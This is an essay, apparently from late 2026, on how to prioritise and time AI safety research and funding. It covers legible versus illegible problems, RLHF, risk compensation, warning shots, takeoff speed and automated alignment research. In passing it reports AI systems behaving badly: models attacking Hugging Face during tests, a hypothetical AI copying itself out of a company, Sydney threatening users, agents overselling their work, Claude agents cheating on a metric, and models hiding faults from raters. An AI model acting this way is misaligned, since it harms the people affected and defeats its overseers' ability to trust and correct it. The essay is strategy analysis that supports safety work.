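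Finishing the research three months sooner may bring the solution forward by more or less than three months. If the solution has to go into a major training run and the company starts one every six months, finishing sooner will either get it into an earlier run and save six months, or get it into the same run and save no time. Before paying extra for speed, a funder should find out when the next run starts.

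## Whether solving visible problems early can do harm

A safety project that repeats what companies would have done anyway wastes money. Wei Dai argues that some projects do harm, because they solve the problems everyone can see and so speed up the release of systems with other problems that hardly anyone has noticed.

### Dai's argument

Dai set out the argument in November 2025, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. It runs as follows:

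1. Company leaders and policymakers won't release a powerful AI system, or allow its release, while a legible problem looks unsolved.
2. Solving legible problems sooner therefore brings the release forward.
3. Researchers then have less time to solve the illegible problems, which don't hold up the release.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. A project can therefore start out useful and become harmful once leaders take its problem seriously, because further progress then speeds up the release while other problems are still illegible. Dai advises organisations to change direction at that point.

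Suppose a system has one legible problem and one illegible problem, and either could cause a catastrophe. Researchers will solve the legible problem in six years, or in four with an extra project. Each year, they have a 10% chance of solving the illegible one. If leaders release the system as soon as the legible problem is solved, the chance that researchers have solved both by then is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 46.9%, without the project and 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%, with it. By solving the legible problem sooner, the project leaves researchers two fewer years to solve the illegible one and makes a catastrophe more likely.

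This objection partly conflicts with the worry about duplication. If a company would have solved the legible problem in four years anyway, the project doesn't change the release date, so it can't do harm this way. Someone who accepts both criticisms has to say how much sooner the project solves the problem.

One commenter thought many safety researchers already reason as Dai does, and disagree with him mainly about which problems are legible. Dai treats most technical safety work as legible and philosophical questions as illegible. Many technical researchers think executives don't yet understand the technical problems either, but will understand them by the time the most dangerous systems arrive. They want to have solutions ready by then, which is close to Shlegeris's original advice.

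### Would leaders wait?

Several commenters rejected the first step. One expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. Another thought that without Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's argument, the company would have a worse specification of how its models should behave but would build dangerous AI just as quickly.

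Suppose the leaders in the illustration release the system after five years whatever happens. Without the project, the legible problem is still unsolved by then, while with it, researchers have solved that problem and have a 41% chance of having solved the other one too. The project therefore raises the chance that both problems are solved before release by 41 percentage points if leaders don't wait, and lowers it by 12.5 points if they do. It does harm on balance only if the chance that they wait is above about 77%. This threshold depends on the release date. If impatient leaders would release after three years, the project finishes too late to help, so it does harm on balance if there is any chance that leaders wait.

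Later events have supported the first step of Dai's argument more than the commenters expected. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic's pause fits the argument closely, since better filters would end the pause.

Holding back a release doesn't make a system harmless, though. As another commenter pointed out, a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. Competitors also keep working during a hold. Suppose a project on misuse filters ended a hold six weeks early and brought dangerous capabilities forward by three days, which is about how long the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's training delay to postpone them. If the illegible problem has a 10% chance of being solved each year,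 losing three days lowers the chance of solving it in time by less than 0.1 percentage points. The project's direct benefits could easily outweigh that. The loss would be much larger if every leading company were waiting for the same solution, for instance because a treaty required it.

Rejecting the first step also weakens the case for Dai's alternative. If leaders don't wait for the problems they recognise to be solved, making another problem recognisable won't delay release much, although it may attract researchers. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai suggests it may be better to convince decision-makers that important problems they and their advisers can't see probably exist. They would then have less reason to release a system just because researchers had solved the familiar problems.

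Dai makes a similar criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns mainly on the danger that misaligned AI will take over. If somebody made a breakthrough in alignment, the public might see no further reason to hold AI back, even though many of the problems on Dai's list would remain.

### How work on visible problems affects hidden ones

Wentworth doesn't worry much that progress on legible problems will make people overconfident. He is suspicious of any argument that a real improvement is bad because other people will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the two cases differed because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing.

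He himself worries that the methods people use on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the central example. If human raters reward answers that look good, a model may learn to hide the faults they would have penalised. This could happen even if nobody released the model any earlier. It also calls for a different response, since researchers can look for a better method, as Anthropic's researchers did with blackmail, instead of avoiding the legible problem.

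Other commenters objected that legibility comes in degrees. When leaders only partly understand a problem, trying to solve it may be the best way to explain it to them. Failed attempts can also help. If every new defence against jailbreaks soon breaks, policymakers have a stronger reason for caution.

Legible problems are also easier to work on, because researchers can demonstrate them and test solutions. Dai assumes in his comparison that the two kinds of problem are equally tractable, but one commenter argued that they rarely are. The commenter also argued that safety work is probably most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when its problems are easiest to see. But by then, researchers may have only one year left to solve a problem that needs ten years of thought.

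### RLHF as a test case

RLHF got models to follow ordinary requests, which also made them easier to sell. Its strongest critics think the harm outweighed the benefit. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues that RLHF makes alignment harder because it advances AI and hides misalignment.

Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, had answered both complaints in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His main defence is that RLHF was a prerequisite for harder alignment work. He expected it to fail where people can't judge what a model has done, and wanted to study remedies such as amplification. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper flaws. Debate and amplification also need much of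 the same machinery as RLHF.

Christiano doubted that RLHF had sped up AI much. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF once it was worth more money. A critic replied that if others would have developed it anyway, his work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This is a fair reply, but the products came sooner as well as the alignment research.

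The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that to RLHF. This is 2% to 5% of the critic's guess at total AI investment in 2023, which was $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of the extra money would go directly towards AGI. Christiano estimated the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days.

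They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF to succeed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users in early 2023. The critic relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and took the threats as evidence that a chatbot without it wasn't a viable product. Someone else blamed poor training, since Sydney repeated itself far more than other models trained without RLHF. If both the method and the data were worse, Sydney's behavior doesn't show how much RLHF mattered.

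On the second complaint, Christiano accepted that RLHF can produce behaviour that looks fine but isn't. But he didn't think that leaving superficial faults unfixed would force companies to look for deeper solutions, because they would find another quick fix. He also thought RLHF would make it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. The agents that oversold their work to Greenblatt give some support to both sides. Training probably caused the behaviour, as the critics feared, but it showed up while researchers could still study it safely.

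Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back could have made progress more abrupt. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested more suddenly once they discovered what it could do. Since most useful safety work happens on systems close to the dangerous ones, he thought this abruptness would cancel much of the benefit of a delay. Someone who thinks a gradual takeoff is safer might therefore accept a slightly earlier start.

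The defence that RLHF was a prerequisite for harder work looks weaker on timing. Christiano acknowledged that the follow-up methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited longer before building the basic version. Dai questions both how much the harder work depended on RLHF and how promising that work is. Dai would also ask Christiano whether it would be safer and more valuable to work on problems even less legible than scalable oversight. Even if Christiano was right about 2017, his defence doesn't justify a small improvement to RLHF in 2026, when companies have plenty of experience with it. He never claimed that it would, and wrote that each new project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

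### When safety work makes developers bolder

Dai's first two steps are an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people use a safer system more dangerously. The economist Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) gives a simple model. After others have done an amount of safety work S, a developer chooses the capability C of the system it will release. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe.

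The developer wants the largest expected benefit, (C + k)e^(−C/S). The best choice is C = S − k if S is greater than k, and no release otherwise. The chance of survival is then e^(k/S − 1), which *falls* as safety work increases. This changes once the developer has reached the highest capability that is possible or worth paying for. If k is 1 and the highest capability is 3, the model gives:

| Safety work | Capability released | Chance of survival |
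|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

Trammell compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer.

A commenter replied that developers can become bolder only if they were holding back. If they already release the most capable system they can, extra safety work only helps, as in the last two rows. Trammell agreed in 2024 that developers weren't holding back much but thought that could change, and the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest it has begun to. By the commenter's argument, safety research is most likely to speed up releases at the more careful companies.

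The commenter also pointed out that much technical safety work helps people agree on how dangerous a system is. Such work can make the most optimistic developer more cautious. An evaluation that reveals a danger is therefore less likely to backfire than a fix that makes the same danger look manageable.

### The warning-sign equilibrium

Preventing small failures could also do harm by making people less worried. This is the second half of the September 2026 argument that companies cut their own safety spending when outsiders help them. Failures raise concern, which leads companies and governments to put more effort into safety. That effort reduces failures, so concern falls, and effort falls with it. A project that prevents visible failures may therefore only replace effort that those failures would have prompted.

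How much a foundation's safety work replaces work by companies and governments depends on how strongly they react to incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that there would be 12 incidents a year without any safety work, that each unit of work prevents one, and that companies and governments supply one unit for each incident that occurs. The result is 6 incidents and 6 units of work. If a foundation adds 2 units, incidents fall to 5, and companies and governments supply only 5 units. The total is then 7, so the foundation's 2 units have increased it by 1. If companies and governments instead supply three units for each incident, the same 2 units raise the total by only half a unit, from 9 to 9.5. In this model, the foundation's contribution always increases the total, but by less the more strongly companies and governments react.

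The argument goes further for failures large enough to bring about a treaty or strict regulation. One example is an incident like the Hugging Face attack in which the AI systems also copy themselves out of the company and break into more data centres before somebody contains them. If safety will otherwise be inadequate when AI becomes able to take over, preventing such an incident might remove the best chance of government action. On this argument, preventing it is only "a bit harmful", partly because small failures that researchers leave unfixed could prompt companies to prevent the large ones anyway.

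It also recommends different policies for three stages. In the first, AI can't take over even without special controls, so companies would leave the controls off to keep failures visible. In the second, AI could take over without the controls, so companies would turn them on. In the third, the controls no longer work, so the systems have to be aligned or willing to accept correction.

This would be risky to follow, because nobody knows exactly when the second stage begins, and a company needs time to build monitoring and learn from its mistakes. OpenAI needed a month to extend its monitoring after the July attack, and a company that waited for proof that its models could take over might not have that long.

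People also worry only about failures they hear about. In Booth (2026), *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, an OpenAI employee says that related incidents had been happening internally for some time, and that the company always tries to patch them. Laws in California and New York require companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose even the Hugging Face attack. If a company doesn't disclose an incident, the public may stay calm even if no one has made AI safer.

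### The case against relying on failures

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects first to people hoping for a disaster. Failures hurt people, and *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls this hope callous in people whose job is to prevent disasters. Deliberately leaving a known danger in place is different from choosing to research another problem. But a researcher who can prevent deaths today needs very good evidence that letting them happen would save more people later, and the thermostat argument doesn't provide it.

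Elmore also doubts that people would understand the failure. Suppose an AI system running hospital equipment decides that its intensive-care patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation, and the AI industry may dispute the finding. People would then learn little about AI from the deaths.

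Near misses are even easier to dismiss. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on Elmore's essay, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Some people took Sydney's threats as a sign of danger, but others found them funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. An early attempt at deception will usually look clumsy, and a company can patch it and move on. If nothing terrible follows, people may even become more confident.

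A failure that everyone notices may still not lead to adequate action. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, gives the example of COVID-19, where governments' response fell short of what a much worse pandemic would require. And if a system hid its goals until it could win, there would be no smaller incident for people to react to first.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early AI safety writers were too quick to assume there would be no warning, because current systems have uneven abilities and takeoff may be slow. The Hugging Face attack supports this. Political scientists use the term "focusing events" for sudden events that push a neglected issue onto the political agenda. Elmore accepts that such events can matter if people know beforehand how to interpret them. ChatGPT had this effect on Elmore, who already had a detailed view of what it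 would mean for a computer to talk like a person. Within months, Elmore had left a job in another field and founded PauseAI US.

People can also learn from failures that were stopped in time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that banking rules treat data on near misses as an input to risk management. If monitoring stops an AI agent halfway through a break-in, the company has a record of what the agent tried to do. Publishing that record would give governments much of the warning that a successful attack would have given, without the victims. A funder worried about suppressing warning signs could therefore fund the monitoring on the condition that near misses are published.

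## What to start now and what to leave for later

A project that addresses a neglected problem and does no harm can still come at the wrong time. It may start so early that it solves a version of the problem that never arises, or so late that it needs more years than are left. Takeoff speed affects both risks, and people who agree about takeoff have based different advice on it.

### Ord's reasons to wait and to start early

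In 2014 Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project on when an hour of work against existential risk does the most good. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the less people can tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may then learn that another kind matters more, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the work anyway.

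He gives four reasons to start early:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, turning it round saves more effort the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement.** Someone who learns a skill at the start of a career has more years to use it, and the same goes for an organisation that becomes more efficient.
- **Growth.** Early work can bring in people and money. Ord thought one hour of building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
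- **Serial depth.** Some research has steps that depend on each other, as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next.

Ord was least certain about the last of these. Examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

He found it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. A few ordinary doubts are enough to reduce the value of early research that far. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of then taking the right approach, and a 50% chance of being something nobody else would have done. Suppose also that later tools would make the work twice as fast. An early hour is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, of a later hour for which none of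 these doubts remain.

Ord was writing when the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, so he had to allow for about 25 years of uncertainty. A researcher in December 2026 can see much more of what the dangerous systems may look like. If each of the three chances rises to 80%, they multiply to about 51%. But tools are also improving faster than they were. If AI will make the same work three times as fast in a year, an hour of work today is still worth only 17% of an hour then. So the case for waiting now depends less on uncertainty about what AI will look like and more on how good AI will be at the research.

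None of this applies to research that must start now to be finished in time. Ord also accepted some early research for its side effects, such as showing whether a risk is credible or giving the field enough academic standing to attract other people.

### Fast takeoffs or the leftovers of slow ones?

The same year, Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied this reasoning to takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, safety researchers would have a period when they could see what they were dealing with, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps until AI safety had as much support as work on climate change. The total amount of safety work could then become hundreds of times larger. They concluded that direct safety research should generally aim at fast takeoffs, where so little other work would exist that an extra piece would make more difference.

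Cotton-Barratt and Ord give different advice on strategy, because strategic decisions can affect which kind of takeoff happens. They say people should push towards slow takeoffs where they can, since these look safer. One of their examples is "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain. Safety researchers had argued against it because it would probably be hard to understand and control, and this is good advice if takeoff will be fast anyway. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be less able to redesign itself, which could slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought neuromorphic AI might therefore be the better choice overall.

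Shlegeris advises looking for the problems industry will miss. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, he assumes that a slow takeoff will bring in a lot of work from other people. They treat this work as a single total, whereas he asks which problems it will go to.

Suppose, for illustration, that every problem gets one unit of work in a fast takeoff, while in a slow takeoff the problem of invented sources gets 300 units and an obscure problem about values gets only 1.5. Suppose also that an extra unit is worth 1 divided by the number of units the problem already gets. An extra unit on invented sources is then worth 1 in a fast takeoff and 1/300 in a slow one, so almost all its value comes from fast takeoffs. An extra unit on the obscure problem is worth 1 in a fast takeoff and 2/3 in a slow one, so it's a good choice in either.

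The two pieces of advice conflict when work on the obscure problem takes too long to help in a fast takeoff. If f is the probability of a fast takeoff, work on the visible problem is worth f + (1 − f)/300 and work on the obscure one is worth (1 − f)/1.5. These are equal when f is about 40%. A researcher who puts f higher than that should follow Cotton-Barratt and Ord and work on the visible problem; otherwise Shlegeris's advice is better. The threshold depends on the numbers used (it was 18% for projects A and B), so anyone comparing real projects has to recalculate it.

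A problem is worth working on now, whether takeoff is slow or fast, if industry would miss it in a slow takeoff and researchers could still make progress on it quickly. Detecting deception from a model's internal activity might be such a problem if a tool for it could be ready within a year.

In the discussion of the 2014 essay, someone asked whether its advice depends on how hard alignment is. If the problem is so hard that the small amount of work in a fast takeoff has no chance of solving it, adding a little more won't help. The reply was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody had robust arguments about how hard alignment is and people should allow for a wide range of difficulty. That still fairly describes the debate.

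### Why a slow takeoff might not be slow enough

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues for starting now even if takeoff is certain to be slow. Developers can have a faulty program in front of them and still not know how to fix it, so takeoff has to last long enough for people to find a solution and get others to use it. Byrnes would be content to wait if takeoff lasted 100 years. Ten years might be enough if somebody immediately found a cheap solution that everyone could understand, but Byrnes thinks it much more likely that people will need to have thought about the problem in advance.

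Extra researchers can't speed up work in which each idea depends on the one before. The ideas then take years to spread, because other scientists, companies, standards committees and governments all have to accept them. Suppose a solution needs six years of research, four of which have to happen in sequence, and then takes another five years to reach every important developer. Even if thousands of new researchers reduce the other two years of research to nothing, the total is still nine years. If the problem becomes obvious two years into a ten-year takeoff and work begins then, it finishes a year too late.

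This makes serial depth more important than Ord thought. His business examples may have misled him a little, since a company that has decided to build something doesn't first have to convince its competitors to build it too.

Early research can also reduce the extra time and resources needed to build a system safely, which alignment researchers call the "alignment tax". Byrnes thinks that every company might accept a tax of 1% more training time, but that few will accept a hundred times as much computing and three more years of testing. OpenAI accepts roughly 20% extra computing for monitoring, which suggests that companies will sometimes accept considerably more than 1%, at least in the months after a public failure.

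Another of Byrnes's arguments has held up less well. Byrnes counted about a dozen research programmes that might lead to AGI, and wanted alignment researchers to work out which was safest while all of them were still theoretical, because nobody will give up a powerful working system for one that might be safer in 20 years. That was a good reason to start early, but large neural networks trained on text are now so far ahead that the choice has mostly been made.

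Byrnes was replying to someone who thought that the technical problem gets easier if developers have more than one attempt, but that competition between them becomes a bigger danger. Byrnes agreed with the first part but preferred "less hard" to "easier". Both can be right, but the argument from elapsed time doesn't justify starting every project early. Making a chatbot less flattering, for example, doesn't take a decade of steps that each depend on the last, so it can wait for the people who will do it anyway.

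### Leaving problems to automated safety research

AI may do much of the remaining research. Shah expects safety research to speed up about as much as capabilities research, and told 80,000 Hours that he would do little to prepare for this now. He acknowledged that the two kinds of research differ, but expects the differences to be fairly small by the time AI can automate either. Nobody knows yet what the automated researchers will be like, and he thinks it is much more efficient to work on other things and adapt when they arrive. This is Ord's nearsightedness argument again.

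Shah is less hopeful about governance, and speeding it up is one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers. Wiblin objected that several groups, including Forethought and the funder Coefficient Giving, were keen to use AI in governance. Shah replied that such groups are a small fraction of the people who govern. Wiblin then suggested that a specialised body such as AISI might get permission to use AI more freely than other agencies. Shah called this a nice baseline but hoped for something better, though he said he hadn't worked out what.

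Christiano has warned that AI may become dangerous before it is good at alignment research. Researchers would then have no period in which they could safely rely on its help, however fast it worked. The order of these two developments therefore matters more than the AI's speed. If AI can triple the pace of alignment research six months before it becomes dangerous, researchers get the equivalent of 18 months of work. If it becomes dangerous first, taking more time would help, but only if every leading developer did so.

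Even AI that isn't working against anyone could produce bad safety research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research is unlike capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, so they train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well that evidence applies to the real system. Experts disagree about such judgements and can all be wrong in the same direction.

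In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps produce an overall estimate of the probability that the next one is "scheming", meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate looks low enough, developers put that next generation to work on the one after it. One overconfident estimate could let a misaligned system into the research process.

It is particularly dangerous to treat evidence as independent when it isn't. Suppose five tests each miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. Now suppose the tests share an assumption that is wrong 10% of the time, and that they all miss the model when it is wrong. Each test can still have a 20% miss rate, but all five now miss the model about 10% of the time. A developer who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the chance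 of this by a factor of about 300.

Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI for several reasons:

- Training favours work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model being tested what the test is for.
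- Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all make the same mistake.
- AI can produce far more research than people can check for hidden connections.
- Solutions for superhuman systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and then abandoned the idea. Alignment researchers may not have decades to discover a mistake, because the test that exposes it could be the release of a misaligned system.

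Two experiments at Anthropic show where automation already works. *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an attempt in April 2026 to have Claude agents find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stood in for people and the strong one for a future AI smarter than them. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it reached its full ability. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a result of 79.4% scores 0.97.

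OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the agents recovered 97% of the gap, far more than human researchers did. The agents also found ways to cheat on the measure. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the result on a production model.

The best repairs that agents made in Chen and colleagues' experiments also worked on larger models. Anthropic calls this kind of work comparatively safe to automate because a fixed benchmark measures whether a repair worked, so there is no fallible human judge for the agents to mislead. This supports Shah's view for problems with a good benchmark and Bowkis and colleagues' view for the rest.

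So it makes sense to leave most repairs of measurable faults to automated researchers, but not the design of the measures. Somebody has to decide beforehand what evidence would justify trusting a system, how to combine results that share assumptions, and how people can check an argument they couldn't have thought of themselves. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for tasks like these. Developers can train them on easier tasks and hope that good performance carries over, or use scalable oversight to improve the judgements used in training. Both have unsolved problems that people can work on now. Irving, who co-wrote their paper, has since founded Resolution, a nonprofit that Reed describes as pursuing a portfolio of neglected research bets.

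In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, the AI forecaster argues that society should prepare to hand safety work over to AI. She wants better early warning that AI is automating AI research, and a plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates. Without such a plan, agents that could do months of safety research may work on capabilities instead.

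Some problems don't fit this plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people can't always delegate the challenges of rapid AI progress to future AI. The challenges they list include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

### Which dates to aim at

People choosing projects also have to decide which AI timeline to plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Takeoff would probably be faster in the earlier scenarios, so the comparison also bears on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice. "Leverage" here means how much good a strategy does if a given scenario happens, however likely that scenario is.

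People often say that preparing for advanced AI to arrive early offers the most leverage, because fewer people will be prepared and the danger of an AI takeover is greater. Forethought adds that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards. Preventing one is worth much less if twenty people then seize control of the world.

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated how likely a very good future is if AI doesn't take over. They multiplied four probabilities, each of which assumes that everything above it has gone well:

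| Probability | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| People reflect well and reach good agreements | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

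Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more if full automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027 by Taylor's estimates (0.27/0.21 = 1.29), and 54% more by MacAskill's (0.068/0.044 = 1.54). A researcher who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore aim at 2027 only if the reduction there would be more than 1.29 points by Taylor's estimates, or 1.54 by MacAskill's. Preventing a takeover is also worth more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, by a factor of 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill, mainly because both expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045.

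The ratios are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill call several of the inputs "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. Nearly all the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. If those rows were the same for both dates, the ratios would fall to 1.04 and 1.06. Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of whether people in power will have good enough values also differ by more than a factor of three, which shows how little anyone knows about it.

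The ratios also don't account for how likely each scenario is. If someone thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one, the required advantage doubles to about 2.6 or 3.1 times.

Forethought's advice depends on what people have to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably plan for early dates, which would leave no time to train anyone else. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should plan for even later dates.

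Ord reaches a similar view with a different argument in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now, and argues that nobody has the evidence for a narrower range. For example, it takes about five years to write a book and for it to have an effect, and he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first. That reduces the book's expected value by 20%, which is a small loss if the book was several times better than the next option. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI comes first.

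This calculation is only as reliable as the one-in-five estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and on that view even a project that produces results in 2029 loses more than half its value. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, who gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI research within five years, thought most people should focus on early dates, partly because work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later dates is less often useful if AI comes early. That is a good reason to favor early dates when two projects otherwise seem equally good, but it doesn't help with work that takes ten years no matter when it starts.

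### A procedure for a researcher

A researcher with a particular project in mind can go through these steps:

1. List everything that has to happen in sequence before the result protects anyone, including a company's adoption of it, and add up the months. Compare the total with an early date and a late one instead of a single best guess.
2. Ask the people most likely to do the same work whether they plan to, and when.
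3. Ask whether an AI agent could do the work if it had a reliable score to improve. If so, build the score and leave the improvement to agents. If experts would disagree about whether the result was right, people should start now.
4. Estimate what the project adds in a fast takeoff and in a slow one, and weight the two by probability.
5. Plan the first six months so that they produce something other people could use if the rest never gets finished, such as a clear statement of the problem or a test for it.

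A project on how to combine evidence from safety tests that share assumptions is a good candidate for an early start. It has no obvious benchmark, its parts depend on each other, and companies will need the results before they hand research over to AI. A project to reduce a form of flattery that already has a benchmark fails the second and third steps, since companies are working on flattery and agents can already reduce it.

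Four developments should make the researcher reconsider:

- A company starts hiring a team for the same problem. The researcher should find out what the team will leave out and move there, or stop.
- Agents reproduce a month of the researcher's work in a day, and independent experts can't find serious errors in it. Checking the agents' work is then a better use of time than competing with them.
- New models start to reason in a form that people can't read. The researcher should repeat the most important experiments before relying on results from older models.
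- The expected date moves so far forward that the remaining steps no longer fit. It is better to publish an unfinished result than to finish it too late.

### A procedure for a funder

Funders also have to decide how much to spend now. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that large donors should do most of their giving during the explosion, because their investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then and AI workers would solve the problem of hiring enough good people. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. He also worries that the whole argument fails if good philanthropy depends on lessons that people can only learn in sequence from real projects, which is Byrnes's point about elapsed time applied to money.

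MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, according to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund, which runs grant programmes, recommends 30% to 50%. It points out that many future donors hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion now provides half of that year's funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share falls to 1%. Manifund also argues that new organisations need time to learn what works and earn trust.

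Manifund's argument is stronger for work that has to start early, and MacAskill's for work that AI will be able to do. A funder can use both:

1. Assign probabilities to early and late dates and to fast and slow takeoffs, and put some money behind each serious possibility.
2. For early dates, find people who already know the field and can start within weeks. They will usually run out of time before the funder runs out of money.
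3. For later dates, pay now for things that take years, such as training researchers, founding organisations, foundational research and preparing governments to use AI.
4. Keep a reserve for automated safety research. Before it is needed, agree with AI companies on access to models and computing, choose the first tasks, and find people who can review the results.
5. Review the split every six months, with the signs for changing it written down in advance.

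| Sign | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| A company starts paying for the same work itself | End or redirect the grant, unless its purpose is an independent check |
| Agents' repairs keep working on production models | Spend more of the reserve on computing and reviewers |
| Agents' results look good but fail on production models | Keep the reserve and fund better measures |
| Forecasts of full research automation fall from years to months | Release the reserve and stop starting projects that need years |
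| AI progress slows for a year or more | Move money towards training, new organisations and long research |
| Governments begin funding the field on a large scale | Move to problems that officials don't yet recognise |
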